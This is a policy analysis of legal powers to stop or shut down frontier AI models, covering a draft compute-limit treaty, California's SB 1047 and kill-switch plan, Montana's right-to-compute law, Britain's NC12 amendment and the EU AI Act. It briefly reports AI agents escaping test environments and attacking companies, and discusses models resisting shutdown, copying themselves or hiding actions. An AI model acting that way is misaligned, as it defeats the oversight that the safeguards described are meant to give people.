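To enforce these limits, countries would move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. Sixteen chips running at 40 per cent of that speed would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster could therefore do some medium-sized work, but would take years to reach the size that the draft bans.

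Engineers commonly estimate the computing in a run by multiplying the number of weights by the number of pieces of training data, then by six. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The same method gives these results for two later models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Arc Institute's Evo 2, which learned from DNA sequences:

| Model | Weights | Pieces of training data | Estimated operations | A new run of this size under the draft treaty |
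|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | Allowed with monitoring |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned without special permission |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Banned, at 38 times the limit |

None of these runs would reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which is a hundred times the treaty's limit. The two differ because the FRONTIER Act's threshold is meant to identify developers that the government might need to stop, while the treaty's limit would prevent anyone from training a model as large as those of recent years.

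The draft treaty would preserve access to current AI applications considered safe. A hospital could keep using a model trained before the agreement, although large services would have to run in monitored facilities. The treaty's oversight body could also permit training runs above the limit in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Such permission works like a waiver and would matter for models such as Evo 2, which exceeds the limit without being a general-purpose chatbot. Granting it automatically to all biology models would be a mistake, because a model that helps design treatments may also help design a pathogen. The reviewer would therefore need to examine the biological danger separately from the danger of superintelligence.

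Because better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit, the draft also bans some research that could lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This restricts even scientists who never run a large model.

### Safety research

The best reason to exempt safety research is that a halt achieves little if nobody uses the time to make the model safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may have to repair a model before the Secretary will lift an order, and testing the repair means running the model. Researchers might also need to deliberately train a faulty copy to learn how the fault develops. The draft treaty allows for such work by letting its oversight body grant special permission for safety evaluations.

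Some training can make a model both safer and more capable. Teaching a model to reliably follow instructions reduces accidents, but it also makes the model a better hacker if someone instructs it to hack. The developer has a commercial reason to call this training safety research. Testing can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

A cap on computing would help, as the ton limits did for small gold mines in 1942, but a percentage cap could still allow large training runs. One per cent of a 10²⁶-operation run is 10²⁴ operations, about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. An order should probably approve individual experiments, each with its own computing limit and an isolated network. Outside evaluators could check the results, so the developer would not be the only judge of whether the work was still about safety.

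### Defence projects

Military officials would argue that stopping AI training for defence could leave the country behind an adversary that continued. They could add that armed forces need advanced models to defend against other countries' models, and that classified facilities are better guarded than commercial ones.

The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this by excluding risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. An agency training its own model would probably be exempt. It is less clear whether a contractor's training run for the Pentagon counts as government activity, particularly if the danger is that the model will escape the contractor's control rather than that the military will use it. In that case, the Secretary could still try to stop the contractor.

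The case against a defence exemption is that government ownership does not make a model safer, and secrecy means fewer outsiders can notice a mistake. A commercial developer might also move a halted run into a defence contract, just as some gold mines stayed open because they already had a wartime serial number.

The objection is stronger in an international agreement. Chinese inspectors could not confirm that a secret American run was small or harmless, and American inspectors would have the same problem in China, so each government would have a reason to continue its own run. A narrower exemption could allow the military to keep using and guarding existing models while barring new runs above the common limit.

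### Fine-tuning models already in use

Outside users are more likely to notice losing fine-tuning than any other form of training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own scans because its machines produce slightly different images. A bank might update a fraud detector when criminals change their methods. Without these updates, both systems would keep running at first but could gradually become less accurate.

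Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens of hospital text would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/24,000 of the draft treaty's limit for post-training. The treaty would therefore allow most such work even without a hospital exemption.

A FRONTIER order against the underlying model would also cover modified versions, however little computing the modification used, unless the Secretary writes otherwise. A hospital that fine-tuned the model through the developer's service after learning of the order might even count as helping the developer break it. A short clause allowing existing customers to make routine updates would remove that risk.

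The clause should still have limits, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing, and repeated post-training can add substantial capabilities. An exemption could cover an unchanged medical or fraud-detection task, provided the user does not alter the safeguards or give the model new tools. If the order concerns a fault in the weights, continued fine-tuning could spread the fault to more products, and the Secretary would have good reason to stop the fine-tuning.

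### Scientific computing on the same chips

Universities and companies use AI chips for weather forecasting, drug research and physics as well as for training language models. An order against a named model would not affect this other work, but exemptions become an issue when a government closes a cluster or, as under the draft treaty, monitors chips regardless of their use.

The argument for letting scientific work continue is that stopping a weather simulation, for example, could do harm without reducing the danger, because it produces a forecast rather than a new frontier model. The argument against is mainly that an exemption would be hard to verify. A developer could label a training job as physics, and the software and hardware that might reliably tell the two apart were still at an early stage in 2025. Some science also involves training large AI models, such as Evo 2, so even an accurate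 label would not always show whether a job should be exempt.

It would be difficult for legislators to exempt buildings used mainly for science, because that use is hard to measure. King & Spalding notes that one of Warner's tax proposals would count a facility as an AI data centre if at least 20 per cent of it is used for AI, and that the proposal does not explain how to calculate the share. A university centre might have 10,000 ordinary processors drawing 300 watts each and 2,000 AI chips drawing 1,000 watts each. The AI chips would make up 17 per cent of the processors but use 40 per cent of the processors' electricity. If an emergency order used the same definition, the centre could be exempt if the share were based on the number of processors, but closed if it were based on electricity.

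Separate machines would make the exemption much easier to enforce. The university could run forecasts on one set of servers and disconnect those used for training. Where the two have to share chips, inspectors could approve particular jobs and monitor how long they run. That would delay some research, but be less disruptive than closing the centre and harder to abuse than trusting users to label their own jobs.

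## California's shutdown plans and state limits on government power over computing

State legislatures may act before Congress does. California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In November 2026, Newsom published a plan that would let state officials shut down a model in an emergency. A 2025 Montana law, by contrast, limits the state government's power to restrict private computing.

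### SB 1047's full shutdown

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Under the text the California Legislature passed, before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training run, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. The definition did not cover copies held by other people.

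SB 1047's shutdown requirement was broader than that of the AI Kill Switch Act, whose listed measures only stop a model from being served. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to stop a customer's training or serving, which would have helped if a developer refused to act.

SB 1047 required the developer, when shutting down, to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The federal bill has similar wording but places the duty on the official who writes the rules.

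The duty to consider disruptions to critical infrastructure exempted no one from a shutdown. If a water utility used the model to control its pumps, the developer would have had to consider that a sudden stop could interrupt the water supply. It could then have given the utility an hour to switch to manual control, or stopped the model at once, because the utility had no right to notice or an extension. A pharmacy that used the model to check prescriptions would have had an even weaker position, because losing one pharmacy's software would hardly disrupt critical infrastructure as the bill defined it. The duty would rarely have mattered for training, since few outsiders depend on an unfinished model.

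SB 1047 gave defence users firmer protection. The bill did not apply where its requirements would strictly conflict with a federal contract, so a developer bound by contract to keep a model available to the military could probably have done so. No state official would have had the power under the bill to order a shutdown, and the Attorney General would have had to sue and ask a judge for an injunction.

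In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction* quotes his complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He did not specifically criticise the shutdown duty. But a law that followed his reasoning would treat the same model differently when it drafts letters than when it controls pumps, and developers find it much harder to separate uses than models.

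In 2025, a California State Assembly committee tried a milder approach, amending a bill to require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident.

### The executive order of 18 September

Newsom returned to the idea after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) told the state's Government Operations Agency to consult the Office of Emergency Services and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The recommendations were to cover, among other subjects, a "kill switch" for frontier models. An independent verification organisation, an outside body that the state approves to assess AI systems, would keep checking that the switch worked.

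The order did not stop any model or give the state power to stop one, so it needed no exemptions. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that it also did not require companies to install a kill switch. Newsom acknowledged that the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

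### The November plan

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends requiring companies to prepare protocols for containing a dangerous model and allowing the state to "order an immediate shutdown in an emergency", according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Four outside experts advised on the report, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford.

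Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes protocols that developers would write with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent bodies would test the protocols regularly, partly to confirm that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The developer would have to contain a fault as soon as it found one. The state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act, and a complete shutdown would be the last resort.

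| Question | The plan's answer |
|---|---|
| Who could order a halt? | State officials |
| On what evidence? | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk that humans will lose control |
| When would a court review it? | Afterwards, if the developer challenged it; the order would stay in force unless a judge suspended it |
| When would it end? | Once the imminent danger had passed |
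| What about essential users? | Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat |

Most of these details come from UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu report. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order and update its safety guidance.

The governor's summary of the recommendations does not mention hospitals, utilities or any other essential user. The rule requiring officials to use the least restrictive measure would still protect many of them. If criminals were misusing a model through a few accounts, officials would have to suspend only those accounts, and hospitals would keep their access. But the rule requires officials to consider only what is enough to remove the danger. If the model had begun hiding its actions from everyone, officials might have to shut it down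 completely, and hospitals would lose access even if they urgently needed it. To address that harm, the legislature would have to add a separate duty to weigh it, or at least to allow time for a fallback.

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already has some of the information it would need. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, usually every three months. Under the California Legislature's *Government Code section 11549.65*, the office also analyses the threats that generative AI poses to the state's critical infrastructure. The summaries and the analysis both cover the damage AI might do. They would not show which hospitals could not manage without a particular model, so the office would have to ask for that information.

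Two other recommendations would make an order more timely. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and within 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. The rules would also cover companies that spend heavily on AI research, whatever their revenue, according to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. That would include a developer with a dangerous new model and few sales, which the federal bill would not cover.

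The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor. Outside users would hardly need an exemption from such a cap, as with a halt to training, but officials would have to decide whether security staff could still use the model to repair its own faults.

None of this is law. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, promised to put "real shutdown authority into law" in a statement reprinted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). The same collection quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had expected the shutdown proposal to be "kind of silly" but thought it contained useful points about how such powers should work. The governor's office chose these statements,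 so they show who supports the plan but not how widely it is supported.

### Stopping a model before a court has ruled

An order would bind the developer before any judge had seen the evidence, which is the plan's most contestable feature. A developer could object that due process entitles it to a hearing first. Officials may also be wrong, as Anthropic said they were about Fable 5.

An order against a model's answers could also raise a free-speech problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing system partly because the censor did not have to go to court promptly. Under California's plan, the developer would likewise have to bring the case. The state would reply that it was stopping dangerous conduct, such as hacking, rather than censoring what a model said.

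Good precedent supports letting the government act before a hearing in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors immediately close a surface mine if it endangered the public. The justices relied on the mine owner's right to a quick review. Officials had to answer an owner's request for temporary relief within five days, and the closure lapsed after thirty days unless they held a hearing. Pennsylvania's court accepted a weaker procedure for the pandemic closures.

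Supporters of the plan could add that the developer would usually have had a chance to act first, because the state would intervene only after the company had failed to. A judge can also suspend an order within days. These protections are reasonable for the developer, which mostly stands to lose money. They would help a hospital with no fallback much less, because patients could be harmed in the first hours and the plan gives developers, rather than hospitals, the right to challenge an order. Deadlines like those in the mining law would help, as would a day's delay for essential users whose own use of the model was not part of the danger.

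A fast procedure also creates a security risk. The Indian Express warns that hackers might take over a shutdown mechanism. Someone who forged a state order could cut off every hospital that relied on a model, so the developer would need a reliable way to confirm that an order was genuine.

### Montana's right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act, Senate Bill 212, was the first state law to protect the ability to privately own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes, which it treats as part of the rights to property and free expression. Any government restriction on that ability must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Courts apply nearly the same test, strict scrutiny, to laws that limit fundamental rights, and those laws often fail it.

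An emergency order would have to pass all three parts of the test. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest. Necessity would depend on the evidence and on whether the developer had offered to fix the problem. Narrow tailoring would limit the order to what was needed, so the state could more easily justify stopping one dangerous model than closing the building that housed it.

In the hypothetical data centre with three tenants, the test would give two of them much of the protection of an exemption, without anyone having to put them on a list. Montana officials who could disconnect the first company's servers would struggle to justify cutting off the scan-reading service and the hospital's records. But the test would protect an advertising agency as much as a hospital, because it depends on the right to compute and not on what society needs. The protection would also come late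 if the tenants had to sue to enforce it.

The act names some compelling interests, including preventing fraud that harms the public, harm from deepfakes, and nuisances from data-centre buildings, such as noise. The list is not exhaustive, so stopping a rogue model could also qualify.

A separate provision covers critical infrastructure that an AI system wholly or partly controls. After deploying the system, the organisation must develop a reasonable risk-management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. A sensible policy for a power station would say who takes over if the model stops, but the act does not specify a manual fallback or how quickly it must be ready, so the provision's usefulness in an emergency depends on how seriously the operator takes it.

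In 2025, New Hampshire legislators proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution, and legislators in Ohio introduced a bill similar to Montana's. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model laws for states, has promoted one on the right to compute.

These laws bind only the states that pass them. Montana's act could not stop a federal order under the Defense Production Act, and it would not prevent California from giving orders to a California company that rents servers in Montana.

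### How far a California order could reach

California has an unusual advantage over other states because many frontier developers are based there. According to Newsom's executive order, the state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. A court can order a company under its authority to act outside the state, so an order to a San Francisco developer could in practice take a model offline in Texas or Maine.

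| Where the model is | Could a California order stop it? |
|---|---|
| Served by a California developer from machines in any state | Probably, because the developer can stop it |
| In training at a Texas data centre, for a California developer | Probably through the developer, but not by ordering the Texas operator |
| Served to Californians by a developer based in Texas | Probably within California; less certain elsewhere |
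| Copied to servers whose owner has no link to California | Probably not |

The main constitutional objection is that one state should not regulate business in the others. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though almost all the pork came from other states. The court held that an effect on business outside the state was not enough by itself to strike down a state law. But that law applied to sales in California, whereas a nationwide shutdown would also interrupt contracts that involve no Californian customer, such as a Texas hospital's. California could answer that it was ordering a California company to address a danger created in the state.

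A narrower order could suspend the model only for users in California. Developers can usually estimate a user's location, though a virtual private network can disguise it. Such an order would be poorly suited to a model that was breaking into computers, because someone in Nevada could still use the model to attack a hospital in California. California hospitals would also lose access to a model that hospitals elsewhere could still use.

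A broader order would have California officials deciding for patients in every state, but the state's Office of Emergency Services knows California's hospitals best. Exempting only those hospitals would leave out a rural hospital in Montana that depended just as much on the same model. It would be fairer to exempt a class of users wherever they were, provided the developer had labelled those customers beforehand.

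A proposed ballot measure offers another way to define the state's reach, based on where companies do their research. As the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described it in January, a new AI safety commission would regulate companies above a certain scale that do substantial AI research and development in California. The measure would therefore cover a company of that scale with headquarters in Texas and a large laboratory in San Francisco, but it would also give the company a reason to move the laboratory out of the state.

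Once copies of a model are on independent servers elsewhere, the plan itself accepts that they are hard to disable, Al Bayan reports.

### Whether federal law would displace a state order

President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling officials to identify "onerous" state laws, especially those that might force companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* (2026). Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) describes the order as a threat to preempt California's laws, meaning to override them with federal ones. The administration has also repeatedly suggested a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and tied some broadband funding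 to states' compliance.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the administration can challenge the statute in court. California's incident-reporting requirement would be easier to challenge under the December criteria than its shutdown power, because the shutdown power would not make anyone disclose information. The administration needs Congress to preempt state laws broadly.

The next Congress is unlikely to pass a standalone preemption law, because it would need many Democratic votes in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks there may be large bipartisan majorities for federal kill switches, and suggests attaching AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass. Opponents of state regulation could also attach preemption to those bills, or accept a federal shutdown power in exchange for overriding state shutdown powers.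 Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would avoid that trade by letting stronger state laws stand.

If Congress overrode state AI laws, how much power California kept would depend on the wording of the federal law. A clause that displaced only laws written for AI might leave the governor's general emergency powers in place. California could then still try to close a dangerous data centre within its borders.

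Federal law could override a particular shutdown order even if Congress never passed such a clause. If the president used the Defense Production Act to make a developer keep serving American hospitals, and California ordered the same developer to stop, the developer would have to obey the federal order. The Pentagon could also argue that a state may not interfere with its operations by cutting off a model it uses. The military might therefore keep the model under an order that did not exempt it, while a hospital would need federal officials to intervene.

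## Britain and the European Union: closing facilities that the law calls essential

In the United States, facilities classed as critical infrastructure mostly receive advice and offers of help. In Britain and the European Union, their operators increasingly have binding duties to prevent interruptions and recover from them quickly, and both are applying those duties to data centres. An order to close a data centre would therefore go to a company that also has a legal duty to prevent interruptions. MPs and peers proposed a British shutdown power for AI in 2026, but the government resisted it. The EU can already take a model off its market.

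### How Britain decides which data centres are essential

The British government added data centres to its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. It promised operators closer contact with officials during an incident, but the new status created no legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced on 12 November 2025, would create them, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill would update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, which already require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to manage risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents.

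The bill would cover data centres based on their rated IT load, the most electricity their computing equipment is designed to draw. The threshold is 1 megawatt for a data centre that serves other companies and 10 megawatts for one that serves only its owner. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who took the bill through the Commons committee, said the thresholds were set to cover the centres whose disruption could do most harm without burdening smaller operators (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026)). Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the data centres covered by the bill.

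Capacity is a reasonable guide to how much computing an accident could interrupt, but not to who needs it. A developer's 200-megawatt training site would be an essential service even if no hospital used it, while a 700-kilowatt centre that stored scans for five hospitals would not. An MP on the committee objected that what a company provides can matter more than its size, and Narayan accepted that size was an imperfect proxy for risk (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026)). He pointed to the bill's separate route for designating critical suppliers, which can include small firms.

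Under that route, a regulator could designate a direct supplier to an essential service if a failure of the supplier's systems could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) and its companion transcript record the debates in both Houses. The minister who opened the Lords debate gave the example of Synnovis, a company that analyses blood tests for the National Health Service. Criminals locked its files in 2024, delaying 11,000 appointments. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* puts the cost to the public at £32.7 million.

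Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that a frontier developer could also become a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its model. This is plausible where the company buys the model directly and could not operate safely without it. It is less likely where a hospital uses an appointment-booking firm that uses the model, because the developer does not supply the hospital directly. UK Parliament's list of amendments shows that Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed an amendment to find out whether the bill's separate category of digital services included chatbots.

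Designation would make a developer subject to the bill's directions rather than protect it from a shutdown order. The government could therefore find it easier to issue an order to a company after recognising its importance.

### Two tests of what is essential

Some MPs wanted the bill to cover more sectors. Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative, suggested that the pandemic had left "a fairly good guide as to what is essential", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*. The government preferred a narrower test. An MP quoted the minister in the June debate as saying that the regulations should cover sectors where a computer system failure poses an "imminent threat to life".

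The choice between these tests would affect which AI operations an order exempts. A model that prioritises emergency scans would pass both, but one that plans a supermarket's deliveries would probably pass only the pandemic test, at least for the first few days. The MP who quoted the minister argued that empty shelves could also threaten life, and cited the fear of unrest in 2020. Shops would eventually run out of stock, so a short order could use the government's narrower test, while a longer one could also exempt food distribution.

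Data centres fit the government's test awkwardly, because their failure endangers life only by disrupting the organisations that use them. The bill would require operators to tell customers about incidents likely to harm them, and to give the regulator details such as the operators' own names and addresses (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026)). Officials could use the names and addresses to send a shutdown order, but not to identify the customers that could not cope with one.

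### Amendment NC12

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a shutdown power as new clause 12 of the bill. He wrote it with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). Eleven other MPs, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, supported it.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers". The Secretary could then have directed the shutdown of a whole data centre or of particular AI systems in it. To do so, the Secretary would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

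- Something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer system.
- An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused the problem or contributed to it.
- The problem was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services or critical infrastructure, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

NC12 had no threshold for deaths, money or computing, unlike the American bills. It also did not require the AI to have disobeyed anyone. If criminals used an ordinary model to break into a water company, the Secretary could have acted provided the likely disruption was large enough. NC12 therefore avoids the argument over Fable 5, where a model that helped a hacker might have been obeying its user.

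The power was weaker against a model still in training. NC12 counted a system as "used or deployed" only if the data centre had made it available to many people in Britain or to essential services. A developer that kept a new model to itself could therefore have continued training it, unless another AI system at the site had caused an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, as saying that the amendment would also help if someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, but the clause's wording makes that doubtful.

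### What NC12 would have left running

The amendment contained no list of exempt operations. It gave hospitals, power companies and the armed forces no right to keep a system, and it did not require the Secretary to weigh the harm of losing one. The clause referred to providers of essential services mainly to define which AI systems the power covered. A specialised model with only forty users would normally have been too small to count, but it would have been covered if those users were hospitals.

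This approach makes some sense, because a fault in a hospital's model can hurt more people than a fault in a marketing tool. But large-scale disruption to essential services was one of the dangers that justified a shutdown under the emergency test, and a shutdown could itself cause that disruption. If a model was delaying a tenth of ambulance calls and a shutdown would delay half of them for a day, the Secretary could have met the test by citing the existing delays, without considering those the shutdown would cause.

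In the hypothetical data centre with three tenants, the Secretary could have stopped the first company's model or closed the building. The clause did not require the narrower choice, although a court reviewing the decision would probably have asked why stopping the model was not enough. The regulations could have required the narrower choice, and they could also have exempted the hospital's ordinary records. They were the natural place for a class exemption because ministers would have had to write them before any emergency.

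Other parts of NC12 would have made an exemption easier to operate. Data-centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, provide a secure channel for receiving it and hold regular emergency exercises. A secure channel would have reduced the risk of a forged order. Operators could have learned from an exercise that a hospital's login service ran on the same machines as the suspended model, but only if the hospital took part, which the amendment did not require.

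Under NC12, the data centre could have reopened only after "post-mortem processes", in which the operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. This is sensible for a faulty model, but the clause did not provide for reopening in stages, so the other two tenants would also have faced a long wait while the operator fixed a problem that was not theirs.

### Parliament and the High Court

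NC12 would have required the Secretary, within seven days of a direction, to send Parliament a report giving the reasons and to try to arrange a debate in each House. The Pentagon and Commerce Department orders had no comparable requirement. Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic was in force for fourteen days before he allowed any exceptions. Under NC12, legislators would have seen the government's reasons by the seventh day.

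Failing to install the equipment or hold the exercises would have been an offence. If the Secretary reasonably suspected an offence, the regulations could have let officials close premises or turn systems off themselves. The operator would have been entitled to written notice, and to be told of its right to go to the High Court, only in those cases. The court could then have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, or ordered compensation.

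An operator that obeyed a direction at once would not have had this right under the clause, though it could still have sought ordinary judicial review. Oddly, the cooperative company would have had a weaker claim to compensation than one suspected of an offence. The text applied to action that officials had already taken, although Computer Weekly describes the notice as advance warning. A hospital would have received no notice and had no right to apply.

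### What happened in the two Houses

The Commons debated NC12 with many other amendments on 16 June 2026, four days after the order against Fable 5. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the science committee, cited that order as an example of how a foreign government could interrupt British services. MPs voted on three proposals, including one for a digital sovereignty strategy, which they rejected by 255 votes to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). MPs did not add NC12 to the bill. When the bill reached the Lords, the Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservatives, complained that AI did not appear in it.

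Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a similar power in the Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" that ministers would use only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems used*. His proposal also covered data centres (ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected it, arguing that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking a model at home would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere (TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*).

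That answer is persuasive for a foreign criminal using a model on a foreign server, but less so for a model malfunctioning inside British hospitals, where stopping local use would remove most of the danger. The article's author, who works for the software company ThoughtSpot, adds that shutting down everything to stop one agent would also halt whatever shares its infrastructure. Under NC12, however, the Secretary could have stopped a single system instead.

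The government's position changed during the year. In February, Narayan resisted specific rules on AI because the bill was "technology-agnostic" (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*). By early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national-security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs*). On 19 October, they instead proposed an amendment on AI incidents, with detailed rules to follow after consultation (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

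Commentators disagree about how much that amendment does. Smith describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require them to test their models, with sanctions if they refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a more modest power to gather information after an incident in which people lost "oversight or control" of an agent. Neither mentions a power to shut a model down. Onwurah asked the minister in late November what kind of incident the clause would cover, and according to Miller he replied that he might need to answer by letter. The bill had not yet become law at the start of December, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

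A Commons committee has asked for much more, including a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit deployment and suspend services. It listed the lack of powers to halt unsafe development and deployment among ten weaknesses in British law (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). The power to suspend would apply "where risks cannot be controlled". The regulator's rules would have to address separately whether a hospital could manage without the model.

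### What British ministers could use instead

Part 4 of the bill would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulators and regulated companies when a problem with their computer systems threatens national security. In the Lords, the minister gave the example of ordering an organisation to take technical steps to remove an intruder from its network. An AI agent that had broken into a data centre would be much like an intruder, so the Secretary of State might be able to order the operator to disconnect the servers the agent was using. An order to close the whole building would be harder to justify unless the operator could not find the agent.

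The contents of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) list inspections, penalties and rules for changing or withdrawing a direction, but no separate provision for exempt users. Ministers intend to put copies of directions before Parliament, with an exception for national security (TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). If that exception applied, a hospital might be unable to read the direction that had cut off its supplier.

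Over the summer the government proposed a further power over what essential services buy. According to ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, ministers could order a provider to add security measures, withdraw a supplier's products in phases or, in the most serious cases, stop acquiring them. The power resembles the Pentagon's order to its own units. Phased withdrawal would give a hospital time to adjust, which is more suitable when the government distrusts a supplier than when a model has already begun to attack other systems.

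The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 contains the broadest existing power. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example through deaths or a breakdown in health services, ministers can make emergency regulations to prohibit specified activities and take over property. The need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate, and the regulations must be proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after thirty days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

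Such regulations could shut down an AI service but exempt hospitals, because restoring health services is one of the purposes the Act allows. They could also order a company to keep supplying hospitals. But the government would have to write the exemptions during the crisis, much as Pennsylvania did in 2020. Ministers chose not to use the Act during the pandemic, and if they did use it, a court would expect them to explain why a direction under a more specific law was not enough.

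All these powers work best on equipment in Britain. If a developer in California served British customers from Ireland, closing a data centre near London might not interrupt the service. ITPro quotes Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, who argues that dependence on foreign suppliers already gives other governments an effective kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument because Civo sells a domestic alternative, but the June order supports his point.

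### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask a company that provides a general-purpose model to restrict access to it, or to withdraw or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". This comes much closer to a shutdown button than Article 55, which deals with the developer's own duties to manage risk and, as TechRadar correctly notes, contains "no mention of a red button".

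Restriction, withdrawal and recall would affect users differently. The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing its further supply, and recalling one as taking it back or disabling it. Article 93 applies these terms to the models inside AI systems, so there is some uncertainty about how the definitions carry over. A hospital that had downloaded a model could probably keep using it after a withdrawal but not after a recall. A hospital that sent requests to the developer's servers might lose access either way, because each answer is a new supply of the service. A restriction could exempt a class of users, for example by limiting the model to hospitals.

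The Commission would normally reach such a decision in stages, through its AI Office:

1. The office asks the provider for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it evaluates the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this with an alert.
3. It may open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
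4. The Commission asks for the restriction, withdrawal or recall.

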